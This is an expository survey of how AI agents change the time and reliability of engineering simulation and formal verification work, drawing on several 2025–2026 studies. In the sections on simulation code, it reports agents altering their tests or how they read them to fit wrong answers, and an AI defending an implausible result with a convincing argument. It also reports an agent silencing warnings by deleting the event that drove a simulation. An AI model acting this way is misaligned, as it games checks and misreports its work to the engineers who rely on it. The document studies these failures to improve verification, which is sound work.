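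Later accounts describe geometry and meshing as taking much of an analyst's time, but their estimates differ. A 2018 Sandia poster by Foulk, Crane and colleagues, *A Solid Mechanics Tetrahedral Workflow for 100X Reduction from Design to Analysis*, gives one component's timeline as two weeks of geometry cleanup, six months of meshing, two weeks of set-up and one week of running. A survey of more than 160 manufacturers by the research firm Tech-Clarity found that preprocessing took 38% of simulation time, with finding and recreating faulty geometry among the main difficulties. *CAD-Integrated Electrostatic Boundary Element Simulations with Non-Conforming Higher-Order Meshes* (2025) still describes turning a design into a mesh as by far the most time-consuming task in a simulation.

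AI can already change this division. *FeaGPT* (Qi, Xu and Chu, 2025) describes a system that turns a written request into a finished structural simulation. In a batch of 432 airfoil designs, solving the equations took 5.8 of 7.2 hours, or 80%, while meshing took 73 minutes and geometry 12. The comparison with Sandia is loose, because these are hours of computer time on variants of a standard shape, whereas Sandia counted its analysts' hours. Still, once nobody has to build the mesh by hand, most of the wait is for the solver.

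### What faster desk work gains

Under Amdahl's law, making the four geometry and mesh steps ten times faster would speed up the average Sandia analysis by

1 / (0.27 + 0.73/10) ≈ 2.9

Even if geometry and meshing took no time, the other steps would keep the overall speedup below a factor of 3.7. For heat transfer, where the four steps take 28% of the time, the same tenfold improvement gives an overall speedup of only 1.3. For the component on the 2018 poster, cutting meshing from six months to a day would shorten the total from 31 weeks to a little over 5, a speedup of about 6.

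These gains apply only to the analysis. For a whole project, suppose AI makes all desk work (everything people do at a computer) 20 times faster, while physical validation takes as long as before. The shares in this table are illustrative, not measured.

| Physical validation as a share of the original project | Desk work 20 times faster | Desk work takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 times | 10 times |
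| 40% | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

If validation takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes the rest of the work 20 times faster, the whole project goes 2.3 times faster. Making the rest instantaneous would raise that only to 2.5, while halving the validation time instead would raise it to 4.3. So the case for spending on test equipment gets stronger as AI improves, unless validation was a small share of the original time.

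### Measured shares for testing and approval

Nobody seems to have published how the time spent on a formal modeling project, from the first line of code to sign-off, divides among the six stages. The existing figures cover the development of whole products and combine model validation with product testing.

RAND, a research organization, found in *Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons* (2004) that testing took on average about 21% of development cost for American military aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. If the other 79% of an aircraft program were desk work and its cost fell to a twentieth, the whole program would cost about a quarter as much. But much of that 79% pays for building prototypes and other physical work, so the real saving would be smaller. RAND's figures also leave out tests of single components and the overhead of government test ranges.

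Such percentages depend on what the testing is compared with. DVIDS's *How much testing is enough?* describes a missile program that expected to spend $293 million on testing, which was 30% of its research and development budget but 4% of the missile's lifetime cost. In *The Marginal Cost to Programs of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2011), the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reported an average of only 0.65% across 76 programs, because it counted just the added cost of the final tests under realistic conditions and divided by the cost of buying the whole fleet. None of these figures measures time, and a cheap test can hold up a program for months.

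More recent evidence from defense comes from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the US congressional audit office. It puts the average time for a major weapon program to deliver its first usable capability at about 12 years, up from 10 in 2019. Programs often blame delays on problems found in testing, but GAO says testing is usually where unrealistic plans come to light. If that is right, some of the time that programs record as testing is spent repairing designs, and better models could save part of it.

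Medical devices show the approval stage most clearly. *Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US* (Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues, 2022) examines high-risk devices such as pacemakers. Developers spend about 60 months on design, bench tests and animal tests, then 80 months on clinical studies, and finally wait 17 months for the regulator's decision. That wait accounts for 3% of the cost but 11% of the time. If AI made all the work before the clinical studies 20 times faster, a generous assumption because that work includes animal tests, the total would fall from 157 months to 100, a 1.6-fold speedup. The 60-month figure is an estimate based on interviews with nine experts.

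Another result from the same study favors faster desk work. Only 14% of the projects that start reach the market, and many of the others stop before any clinical study. When Sertkaya and colleagues add the cost of these failures, and of tying up capital for years, to the cost of the devices that succeed, the early stage's share of the total rises from 37% to 85%. A model that identified hopeless designs sooner would therefore save much more money than its share of a successful project's cost suggests.

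Chip design differs because most of the checking takes place on computers. In Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 604 engineers reported that verification takes roughly half of project time. The share was 49% in 2007 and 56% in 2012 according to an earlier survey reported by Siemens, and 53% in 2018 according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report*. Siemens sells verification software and changed how it recruits participants in 2024, so small differences mean little. But verification evidently still takes a large share of project time after nearly two decades of better tools. AI could accelerate much of this work, unlike a clinical study.

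### Rework

Amdahl's law treats each stage as a block of fixed length, yet Sandia's analysts returned to meshing about a dozen times in an average analysis. If a first pass takes T hours, each later visit repeats a fraction r of the work, and there are n visits in all, the step takes

T × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Hardwick and colleagues give the example of an analyst who needs five days to decompose a geometry the first time and one day each time after that, so r = 0.2. Twelve visits to this step take 16 days in total, 3.2 times as long as the first visit alone. Halving the number of visits cuts the total to 10 days, even if no visit gets faster.

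Across all ten steps, halving the time of every first pass would halve the total. Doubling the odds of moving forward instead of back would save about as much, roughly 40% to 50%. Loops that start late take the most time, since an analyst who finds a fault in the results may have to repeat geometry, meshing and all their smaller loops. So a tool that catches mistakes early can save as much time as one that works quickly.

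When a project includes physical tests, the speedup also depends on how many rounds of testing it needs. A 100-day project might have four rounds, each with 10 days of code and proofs and 15 days of tests and review. If AI makes the code and proofs ten times faster, each round takes 16 days and the project takes 64, as Amdahl's law predicts. If AI also catches enough mistakes before testing to save a round, the project takes 48 days. That is a speedup of 2.1, above the limit of 1.67 that Amdahl's law sets for four rounds, because the project now spends less time on tests and review too. If silent errors in the AI's code instead add a fifth round, the project takes 80 days and the speedup is only 1.25.

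The chip survey shows how common such rounds can be. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of custom chip projects got a working design from the first manufactured version, down from 14% in 2024. Most needed several versions. Siemens EDA warns against attributing the fall to a single cause, but it coincided with chips containing more processors and software.

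How long a new round takes also depends on how much old evidence remains valid after a change. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) illustrates this for chip design with invented numbers. Out of 100 units of time, 20 go into writing the design, 10 into review and 70 into checks. An AI that writes the design 20 times faster reduces the total to 81. If only a quarter of the checks have to run again after a change, and keeping track of which ones takes 4 units, the total falls to 32.5. If the change affects everything, the tracking saves no time and the total is 85. For a car, a new braking rule might require new track tests of stopping distance but leave the measurements of tire grip valid, whereas new tires would require rechecking both.

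### Overlap and queues

The calculations so far assume that people finish one stage before they start the next. Suppose instead that the 40 days of code and proofs run alongside 30 days of preparing the test track, followed by 30 days of testing and review. The project then takes 70 days. If the code and proofs take a tenth of the time, the project still takes 60 days, because preparing the track takes 30. That is a speedup of about 1.2 times, even though the labor saved is the same as before. Wang notes that speeding up work may not shorten a project if that work was already finished before a compulsory review or a booked test slot.

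Faster desk work can also create a queue. Wang gives a simple condition for avoiding one:

λ × q × C / m < 1

Here λ is the number of new versions per day, q the fraction the team tests, C the number of days each test takes and m the number of test stations. A team that finishes a version every five days and tests each for two days on its only test track uses the track 40% of the time. If AI lets the team finish two versions a day, testing them all would keep four tracks in constant use. With one track, the team has to discard more than three-quarters of its versions before testing, so the result depends on how well it chooses which ones to test.

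### More models instead of the same model sooner

Gustafson's law accounts for the extra work that people take on with a faster tool. If the team in the 100-day project uses the time it saves to make ten versions of the model instead of one, the project still takes 100 days. The same work would have taken 460 days at the old speed, 400 for the versions and 60 for everything else, so the speedup is 4.6, compared with 1.56 for a single model.

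The larger figure is correct only if all ten versions can share the same 60 days of measurements and review. This is plausible when a team compares ten braking rules for one car on one set of roads. If each version needed its own track tests, the ten would take 640 days. Gustafson's law therefore applies best to families of similar models, like the 432 airfoils.

RAND's account of aircraft testing looks much like an example of Gustafson's law. Engineers told RAND's researchers that simulation and better instruments had made individual tests cheaper. Yet testing's share of development cost showed no clear trend over 20 to 30 years, probably because aircraft became more complex and capable, and test programs grew.

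More models also mean more decisions for people. In Liang's model of the novelty bottleneck, human effort is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where E is the number of decisions in a task and ν the fraction that are novel, meaning that the AI cannot infer what the person wants. The other three terms are the effort per decision of checking the AI's output, correcting it and dividing up the task. Better AI reduces the sum in brackets, but twice as large a task still takes twice the effort. In Liang's simulations, a much more capable agent cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 when 30% of decisions were novel.

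AI reduces a project's calendar time less than its labor when several people have to combine their results. With Liang's invented parameters, AI that multiplies each person's output by ten reduces the best team size from 100 to 18 and total labor by a factor of ten, but it only shortens the project from 100 units of time to 55. The model leaves out physical work, so experiments would add to that time.

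Liang concedes that the proportionality follows from the assumptions. The simulations make the same assumptions, so they cannot confirm it. Some of these assumptions are doubtful for formal models. A trusted proof checker removes most of the effort of checking proofs, however long they are. One decision can also settle many others, as when Quesel and colleagues replaced five braking variables with a single range of decelerations. And an AI that learned a person's intentions during a task would need fewer instructions over time. Liang considers this the most likely way for the proportionality model to fail.

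## Writing simulation code

Faster coding shortens a project only if the code is correct. Several 2026 studies measured both the speed and the correctness of AI agents that write simulation code. Such code has no trusted checker like the one for proofs, so most of these studies compared the agents' results with reference solutions that the agents were not supposed to see.

### From a request to a running simulation

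An agent is a language model that can run programs, read their output and choose its next action. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that operates Abaqus, a commercial finite element analysis program.

The agent starts by turning the request into a complete specification. To show why this matters, Lei and colleagues asked a language model to simulate a cube under compression, without giving a size or material. It returned a 193-line script for a steel cube with 10 mm edges. When they added a step to settle the specification, the agent asked for the edge length, the material, the load and how the base was held, and stated what it would assume if it got no answer.

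Next, the agent writes a plan in which each step has an objective, a list of modeling operations and a way to check the result. An engineer approves the plan before any modeling begins.

The agent then works through the plan one step at a time. It writes a script, runs it on a temporary copy of the model, and checks whether Abaqus accepted the commands and whether the model now contains what the step calls for. For the second check, it reads back quantities such as the number of mesh elements, or renders an image and inspects it. If both checks pass, the change becomes part of the model. Otherwise the agent records the cause and tries again. In one run, it needed four attempts just to mark the points and edges of a hemispherical shell where loads and supports would act.

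Language models become less reliable as their input grows, so the agent regularly discards its conversation and starts a new one from a short summary of the current step and the model built so far. Runs made from about 500 to more than 1,100 calls to the language model, but the input stayed below 55,000 tokens (word fragments).

Lei and colleagues ran six benchmark problems three times each with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025. In 16 of the 18 runs, the answer was within 10% of the published value. One run failed because two steps used different units. The agent detected the mismatch only when it extracted the results, and its repair damaged the simulation model. In the other failed run, the agent reported a stress with the correct magnitude but the wrong sign, and the error passed every check.

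A reviewer, an AI model more capable than the one doing the work, checked each run about seven times and asked for 27 corrections in all. Every correction concerned what the engineer wanted, such as the direction of a load, rather than the software. Because the reviewer wasn't a person, the study doesn't show how much attention a human engineer would need to give.

### Speed and cost

The most detailed figures on speed come from factory simulation. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) introduces SimuLean, a simulator that agents operate through commands such as adding a machine or connecting it to a queue. SimuLean uses discrete-event simulation, which jumps from one event to the next, such as a part arriving or a machine failing, instead of following continuous motion.

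The 18 tasks ranged from a single machine to two real production lines. Claude Opus 5.5 produced valid models in 93 of 108 attempts (86%). In the half of the attempts that used the newer version of the commands, the median time to a valid model was two minutes, and the cost was $1.14 per valid model.

"Valid" here means that a model behaves like a reference model the two researchers had already written. They ran both models 100 times with different random numbers. Throughput and machine utilization had to agree within 5%, and queue lengths and waiting times within 15%, with enough statistical confidence to rule out a chance match. Nobody compared either model with a factory, so the test is verification in the engineers' sense. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira leave validation to whoever uses the model.

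The two researchers, who already knew the simulator, also built two of the models by hand. They took 12 to 14.5 minutes per model, while the agent took about 1.5 minutes. The agent was about nine times faster on these tasks, which each took about 100 words to describe.

A larger test used a published design for a workshop that makes parts of jackets, the steel lattices that support offshore wind turbines. The request was 2,400 words long and covered eight process stages, 13 operators, a welding robot, four overhead cranes and the repair of defective welds. Agents using SimuLean built and verified the model in under an hour on average. A full run, including an experiment and an optimization, took one and a half to three hours and cost $20 to $50.

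Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira estimate from experience, not from a measurement, that an engineer would need about two weeks to build and debug such a model, excluding its three-dimensional view. Their estimate also includes analyzing the plant's data, which the agents did not have to do because the request already contained the processing times, failure probabilities and capacities.

Taken at face value, one hour instead of two working weeks is a speedup of about 80. By Amdahl's law, a speedup of 80 would shorten the whole project only slightly more than a speedup of 9. If coding takes 40 of a project's 100 days, the project becomes 1.55 times faster with a coding speedup of 9 and 1.65 times faster with a speedup of 80.

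According to Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, a panel of simulation experts predicted in 2025 that it would take one to two decades before AI could build a model and run the experiments needed to answer a question. Agents did both in the workshop study, published in November 2026.

### An error in the experts' model

The workshop study also exposed an error in the published model, which specialists had built in the commercial program FlexSim. Their model predicted 4.84 working days per jacket. Agents then wrote three models of the same workshop from scratch in Python with the simulation library SimPy. All three gave between 5.11 and 5.14 days, about 6% more.

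Three separate programs showed the same gap, which one agent's mistake could not explain, so the researchers checked the published model stage by stage. It reserved a crane in the wrong section of the building whenever workers fitted certain parts together. The written request, derived from that model, contained the same mistake. After the researchers corrected both, the published model gave 4.98 days. Nine new agent-built models, three in SimPy and six in SimuLean, came within 0.4% of that figure.

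The correction matters for the design because the workshop has to finish one jacket per five-day week. At 4.84 days the workshop appeared to have some slack, but at the corrected figure of about 5.0 days it meets the target in only about half of the simulated runs.

The close agreement is not fully independent evidence, since the researchers also changed two material-handling rules in the request to match how the original model ran, and Pernas-Álvarez had helped build that model. But the episode shows that a match with a published number can be misleading. Before the correction, the SimuLean models closest to 4.84 days were ones in which the agents had simplified some of the rules, so judging by that number would have favored the cruder models.

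### Right once or right every time

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, because language models generate their output partly at random. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) measured this with an extended version of FEM-Bench, a test of finite element programming. Its 17 tasks include computing how a metal bar deforms permanently, how a thin plate bends and how a structure vibrates.

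Each language model tried each task five times. If c of the five attempts succeed, the chance that at least one of three attempts drawn from them is correct is

1 − C(5 − c, 3) / C(5, 3)

and the chance that all three are correct is

C(c, 3) / C(5, 3)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. With three successes in five attempts, the first figure is 100%, because only two attempts failed, so any three must include a success. The second is 10%, because only one of the ten possible groups of three is all successes.

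When Claude Opus 5 could run and revise its code, it had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 77.1% chance of succeeding all three times, averaged over all tasks. The higher figure is useful only to a team that can tell which of the three programs is correct.

The agents tested their code before submitting it. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 runs in which the submitted code then failed the benchmark, and used AI judges to classify the flaws in the agent's tests. In 73.1% of these runs, the tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs. In one run, the agent tried its program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted mesh. In 70.3%, the agent relied on checks of general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, which a wrong program can also pass.

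In 28.5% of the failed runs, the agent's tests contained the same mistake as its code. Kimi K3, for example, misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate its tests' expected answers. Its tests passed, but the program failed four of the benchmark's five checks. In 12%, the agent changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to fit the wrong answer. In a few others, the test was too loose to detect mistakes. One allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a structure that did not move would have passed.

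These findings led the team to divide the work between two agents. One writes the program, while the other writes tests from the task description without seeing the source code and decides when the program is ready. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts rose to 97.6%, and the chance of succeeding in all three rose to 88.8%.

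A run with the roles reversed shows how the second agent can help. The task was to compute how a rubber-like material stretches, and the coder's first version matched a known solution to eleven decimal places. The tester tried other loads and meshes and found that the program was wrong even when the whole object only shifted sideways. The coder traced this to an incorrect derivative, and the third version passed all 27 of the tester's checks as well as the benchmark.

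The size of the gain from a separate tester is uncertain. When Astra and Fable wrote code without running it, they scored 68.8% and 79.4% on the measure that requires three successes in three attempts. Hamdi and colleagues did not test either of them working alone and able to run code, so part of the improvement may come from running the code.

### When the code runs but the physics is wrong

Many published success rates for engineering agents measure only whether a simulation runs. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) lists ten benchmarks, only two of which compare the numerical results with a known answer. In the others, a simulation counts as a success if it runs to completion or if an AI judge approves it. On FoamBench, a set of 110 fluid-flow problems, an AI judge's scores sometimes differed by about 20 percentage points from scores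 based on comparing the computed flow with the correct one.

Agents can do well even on the strict test. Claude Opus 4.6, working in an ordinary coding tool, solved 96.4% of FoamBench, compared with 88.2% for a specialized system of several cooperating agents. The specialized system's developers had used an older language model, which may explain part of the difference. Shi and Zhang also measured what helped:

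| Change on FoamBench | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring the agent to read a relevant tutorial first | 80.9% | 96.4% |
| Allowing up to ten program runs per problem instead of two | 71.8% | 96.4% |
| Telling the agent to reflect on its files before running them | 96.4% | 96.4% |

But the FoamBench problems are adapted from the official tutorials of OpenFOAM, the program the agents used. A relevant tutorial may nearly contain the answer, so engineers with a new problem can expect less help. The same agent solved only five of the 15 problems in FEABench, which require the program COMSOL.

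*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) examines a harder situation, in which several kinds of physics interact and the user can't recognize a wrong answer. A researcher with no training in fluid mechanics or heat transfer used GPT and Claude to simulate how graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, grows on copper foil. Gas containing methane enters a tube at 300 K, heats to 1,273 K and deposits carbon on the copper. When the researcher asked for the complete model in a single prompt, the simulation never converged. Adding one kind of physics at a time worked, but two kinds of silent error appeared.

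Chiang and He call one of them a false summit: a simulation that converges and looks plausible but contains the wrong physics. Both AI assistants at first used the wrong expression for the methane that the gas flow carries along:

∇·(uY) instead of ∇·(ρuY)

Here u is the velocity of the gas, Y is the share of methane in it, ρ is its density, and ∇· measures the net outflow from each point. Suppose nothing consumes methane, so Y is the same everywhere. In a steady flow, as much gas enters each point as leaves it, so the correct expression is zero. The wrong one equals Y·(∇·u), which is not zero because the gas expands about fourfold and speeds up as it heats. The program treats this expansion as a loss of methane around the hot copper, where a real reaction would also consume methane. One attempt to suppress the effect produced an even larger false loss of about 73%.

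The other kind is silent drift, in which a wrong value passes unnoticed from one stage to the next. GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s, and the researcher discovered this only 13 prompts later. The check at that stage covered the shape of the flow but not its speed. A short calculation would have exposed the error. The gas supply is 100.5 cm³ per minute at atmospheric pressure and 0 °C. At the tube's pressure, about 1/950 of an atmosphere, and at 300 K, this gas fills about 1,750 cm³ per second. Dividing that by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 cm² gives 3.45 m/s. The same calculation with the furnace temperature of 1,273 K gives 14.6 m/s, so GPT probably used the wrong temperature.

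Asking the AI assistant, Claude, whether a result was plausible made matters worse. In one version of the model, carbon covered almost all of the copper within half a second, about 200 times too fast. Claude justified this with an argument about the relative speeds of reaction and transport, and elaborated on the same argument when the researcher asked again. Comparing the equations term by term with published ones revealed an inverted density formula, a wrong unit and several other faults.

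Chiang and He sort the failures they saw into eight categories: wrong geometry, missing physics, misuse of the software's interface, the wrong form of an equation, wrong units or parameters, numerical instability, broken links between parts of the model, and convincing explanations for wrong results. They consider the last category the only one that better prompts alone cannot fix. Explicit instructions from the literature, such as which transport equation to use, cut the number of prompts in the final stage by 91% for GPT and 64% for Claude, but both kinds of silent error still occurred. One researcher worked on one problem and also classified the failures, so the categories are more informative than the percentages.

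A simulation can also be physically consistent but model the wrong scenario. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) had agents prepare simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. One request was to inject 2 kg per second for 1,460 days, then monitor the site until day 3,650. The agents wrote input files that injected 5 or 10 kg per second and did not stop. An automatic check correctly confirmed that the stored mass equaled the injected mass, but at 10 kg per second for the full 3,650 days, the simulated site would receive 12.5 times the requested amount.

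The following table groups the silent errors by what is wrong and lists checks that can reveal them.

| What is wrong | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The form of an equation | Gas density missing from methane transport (Chiang and He) | Switching off the reaction and confirming that the methane share stays constant |
| A value or unit | Gas entering at 14.6 instead of 3.45 m/s (Chiang and He) | Calculating the value separately from known quantities |
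| The link between two parts | Different units in two modeling steps (Lei and colleagues) | Automatic checks across steps |
| The place where a value applies | Sealing rock with the permeability of the storage rock (Taverniers and colleagues) | Comparing each region's properties with the request |
| How the model counts something | Operators recorded as busy during their break (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira) | A rule that nobody works while their station is stopped |
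| The reading of the request | Injection that is too fast and never stops (Taverniers and colleagues) | Comparing the model's inputs and results with the request |

### Automatic checks

In the SimuLean benchmark, agents made 243 attempts across all versions of the experiment. Of these, 207 produced valid models, 30 failed silently by producing models that ran but gave wrong answers, and six ran out of their token budget before finishing. SimuLean's built-in check, which tests whether a model can be built and whether a short run ends without an error or a standstill, rejected none of the agents' models.

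Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira then wrote eight checks on how a model behaves, for example that no parts vanish in the factory. These flagged 16 of the 30 wrong models, but also 21 of the 207 valid ones, so most of the warnings were false alarms. Fifteen of the 16 detections were of the same mistake, in which operators stayed busy during their break. The researchers had already seen that mistake when they wrote the check for it. Automatic checks like these are very good at finding anticipated errors, and the one for busy operators found all 15 cases without a false alarm.

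The researchers also planted 45 defects in correct models. The built-in check caught 4, the eight behavioral checks caught 11, and comparison with the reference model caught 32. For a new factory, however, that comparison isn't possible until someone builds a reference model.

Fixed code can also prevent errors by doing part of the agent's work. Taverniers and colleagues gave their agent documentation and examples for the simulator, which raised the number of correctly structured input files from 5 in 20 to 20 in 20. Yet none of those 20 files led to an acceptable simulation, because the agent got the initial conditions or the well settings wrong. When fixed code calculated these from the request, all 20 simulations were acceptable. This result covers only two kinds of problem, for which the team had already written the rules. An expert has to write such code once, and later projects can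 then reuse it.

Repairs need similar limits. During development, an agent got rid of some warnings by rewriting the entire input file, but it also deleted the event that drove the calculation, so the program finished without simulating anything. Taverniers and colleagues now allow only small edits to an existing file and check that the rest is unchanged.

### Verified components

Engineers can verify the parts of a simulator once and let agents assemble models from them. SimuLean's developers test its machines, queues and vehicles against 43 small reference models after every change to its code. An agent using SimuLean's commands produces a list of settings and a three-dimensional view of the factory. An agent that writes a workshop model in SimPy produces about 700 lines of new code, which someone would have to read.

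But verified parts did not make the models more accurate. On six of the benchmark tasks, the same agent was right in all 18 attempts when it wrote SimPy code and in 15 of 18 when it used SimuLean. With SimPy, it also needed only about a thirtieth as many tokens. For the welding workshop, a complete run in SimPy took 11 to 15 minutes and cost about $2. All three SimuLean failures came from the mistake about operators on their break. The instructions for the SimPy agents defined "busy" as working on a part, which nearly ruled that mistake out. A clearer request may have helped more here than verified parts could. SimuLean does offer a model that a plant engineer can inspect without reading code, which matters if human review is the slow step.

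A verified solver solves its equations just as accurately when the inputs are wrong, so choosing parameter values remains a separate task. *PDE-Agents* (Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen, 2026) describes agents that run heat-flow simulations on a solver whose errors shrink with the square of the mesh spacing, as theory predicts. In regular use, 97.8% of 1,369 simulations completed successfully. The team also asked for simulations of three fictional materials whose properties appeared only in the system's database. Without access to the database, the agent invented the properties and scored 0.34 out of 1 for using the right ones, compared with 1.00 when it had access.

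### Independent models

Building a second model is the most general of these remedies, because it can expose errors nobody anticipated. A second model revealed the crane mistake in the workshop after specialists had built the first and published results from it. Another SimPy version costs about $2, so cost is no longer a reason to build only one.

But several simulation models from the same AI may share a mistake. In 15 of 18 attempts at the task with the operators' break, the agents made the same mistake, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer. In another task, the request stated that demand had doubled, but the starting model already included the increase. Agents using two different language models doubled it again in all nine attempts. The agents in the study never asked a question. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira suggest having the agent list everything unclear in a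 request before it starts, though they did not test this.

Models are more useful as checks on each other when they are built separately, as the specialists' FlexSim model and the agents' SimPy programs were. But the processing times and probabilities in the request given to the agents came from the FlexSim model. If welding a part actually takes longer than that model assumes, all of the corrected models will agree on the same wrong results.

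## Writing models in formal logic and proving their properties

AI can also translate a description of a system into formal logic and find proofs about the result. A trusted checker then accepts or rejects each proof. Researchers measured AI's skill at both translation and proof in 2025 and 2026, mostly on problems that fit on a page.

### A car controller as a game

Differential game logic extends differential dynamic logic, the logic used in the braking proof, by assigning each choice in a model to one of two players, called Angel and Demon. In a model of a machine, Angel usually makes the controller's choices and Demon makes all the others. KeYmaera X supports both logics.

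Suppose that the car approaching the obstacle has a controller that decides at least once every T seconds whether to hold its speed or brake. One round of the game looks like this:

| Step | Meaning | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| a := 0 ∪ a := −b | Hold the speed or brake | Angel |
| t := 0 | Restart the clock | Nobody |
| x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T | Drive for at most T seconds | Demon picks how long |
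| Repeat | Play another round or stop | Demon |

As before, x is the distance covered and d the distance to the obstacle. The statement to prove is

v² ≤ 2b(d − x) → ⟨game⟩ x ≤ d

The angle brackets mean that Angel can play so that x ≤ d is true at the end, whatever Demon does. Demon can stop the game at any moment, so Angel wins only if the car never passes the obstacle.

Angel can win by always braking. A more useful strategy holds the speed while there is still room to brake later. In the next T seconds the car covers at most vT, so Angel can safely hold the speed whenever

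v² ≤ 2b(d − x − vT)

For a car at 30 m/s with b = 6 m/s², an obstacle 80 m away and ten decisions a second, this is true only in the first 2 m. After that the car has to brake. The proof treats b as a symbol, so it holds for every positive value. If a test on a wet road gives a lower b, the proof doesn't need to be repeated, but someone has to check whether the car still meets the assumption to the left of the arrow.

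### Invariants and barrier certificates

Demon can repeat the round any number of times, so a prover can't check the rounds one by one. Instead it uses a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start and after every round. Here the invariant is v² ≤ 2b(d − x), which means the car can still stop in time. The prover has to confirm that the assumptions imply the invariant, that any round that starts with the invariant true also ends with it true, and that the invariant implies x ≤ d. The check of a single round applies to every round, so the proof holds for any number of rounds.

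Within a round the car moves continuously. A differential invariant is a condition that this motion preserves, and the prover can confirm it from the differential equations without solving them. This matters because most differential equations have no solution that can be written as a formula. The certificate in the braking proof is a differential invariant, since the rate of change of v² + 2bx is zero while the car brakes.

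Barrier certificates use the same idea to separate safe from unsafe states. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, define one for continuous motion as a function B of the system's state that is

- zero or negative at every possible starting state,
- positive at every unsafe state, and
- decreasing wherever it equals zero.

To become unsafe, the system would have to cross from negative to positive values of B, which the last condition rules out. In one of their examples, four quantities change according to

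x₁' = −x₁ + 4.5,  x₂' = x₁ − x₂ − 3,  x₃' = −0.5x₃,  x₄' = −0.3x₄

This system comes to rest at the point (4.5, 1.5, 0, 0). The AI proposed the squared distance from that point, minus 25, so B is zero on a sphere of radius 5. All starting states are within about 3.2 of the center, and all unsafe states are at least 8.7 away. If p = x₁ − 4.5 and q = x₂ − 1.5, the rate of change of B is

−(p² + (p − q)² + q² + x₃² + 0.6x₄²)

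The bracket is a sum of squares, so B decreases everywhere except at the center, and the system can't leave the sphere.

A Lyapunov function is a similar certificate for stability. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. The energy of a pendulum with friction is a Lyapunov function, and so is the squared distance in the example above.

### Finding a proof and checking it

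A student could check the sphere in a few lines, but someone first had to think of it. Fu, Li and You (2026) note in *SLyM* that no general method exists for constructing Lyapunov functions, even where theory guarantees that such a function exists. Taheri and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide safety for all hybrid systems, even when limited to systems in which every quantity changes at a constant rate between switches.

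Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, explain the gap for polynomial certificates. To prove the condition on the rate of change, a solver looks for a helper polynomial λ that makes

(rate of change of B) − λB

negative throughout the region of interest. If both B and λ are unknown, their coefficients multiply each other. The resulting problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Once an AI has proposed B, the remaining unknowns no longer multiply each other, and standard optimization software can usually find them in seconds. If the AI's proposal is wrong, the software finds no valid λ and rejects it.

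Checking a finished proof is mechanical, because every step must match a rule on a fixed list. But a certificate becomes a finished proof only once someone proves its inequalities. A general procedure can settle inequalities between polynomials, though it can be extremely slow when there are many variables. No procedure can settle every case when the formulas contain sines or cosines.

KeYmaera X passes such arithmetic to outside programs such as Mathematica and the solver Z3, so users have to trust those as well as its small core. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) presents a library for proofs about control systems in which Lean's small kernel rechecks everything. The paper warns that a slight change to a definition can make a false statement provable. The kernel can't detect such a mistake, so a person has to read the definitions.

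### Translating physics problems into logic

Proving something about a system requires a model of it. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, tested whether AI can write such models through autoformalization, which means using AI to translate ordinary language into a formal language. The team had language models translate 20 hard undergraduate problems about motion into differential game logic. The prompt included up to four solved examples. If KeYmaera X couldn't read the formula, the language model received an error message and had up to three chances to fix it.

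The same problem has many correct models, so the team could not simply compare the AI's text with a reference. It checked whether each model led to the textbook answer. In one problem, a point covers half of its distance at speed v₀. It then travels at v₁ for half of the remaining time and at v₂ for the other half. Its average speed is

2v₀(v₁ + v₂) / (2v₀ + v₁ + v₂)

For speeds of 60, 20 and 40 km/h, the average is 40 km/h. In the game version, Angel moves the point through its three phases while a second point travels beside it at a constant speed w. Angel wins if both points have covered the same distance at the end. A program works backward from this condition to find when Angel can win. If the model is correct, Angel can win exactly when w equals the value given by the formula above.

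In one version of the model, Angel could win with any value of w by running every phase for zero time, so that both points covered no distance. The program exposed this loophole, and fixing the distance in advance closed it. The comparison also revealed assumptions that the textbook had left out, such as that the distance is greater than zero. A separate test rejected models in which too few variables changed, because a language model could otherwise pass by writing down the answer as the winning condition.

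Each language model had five attempts at each of the 20 problems, and the team counted the best one. GPT-4o succeeded on 20%, GPT-4.1 on 45% and o3, a reasoning model, on 70%. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o failed on every problem.

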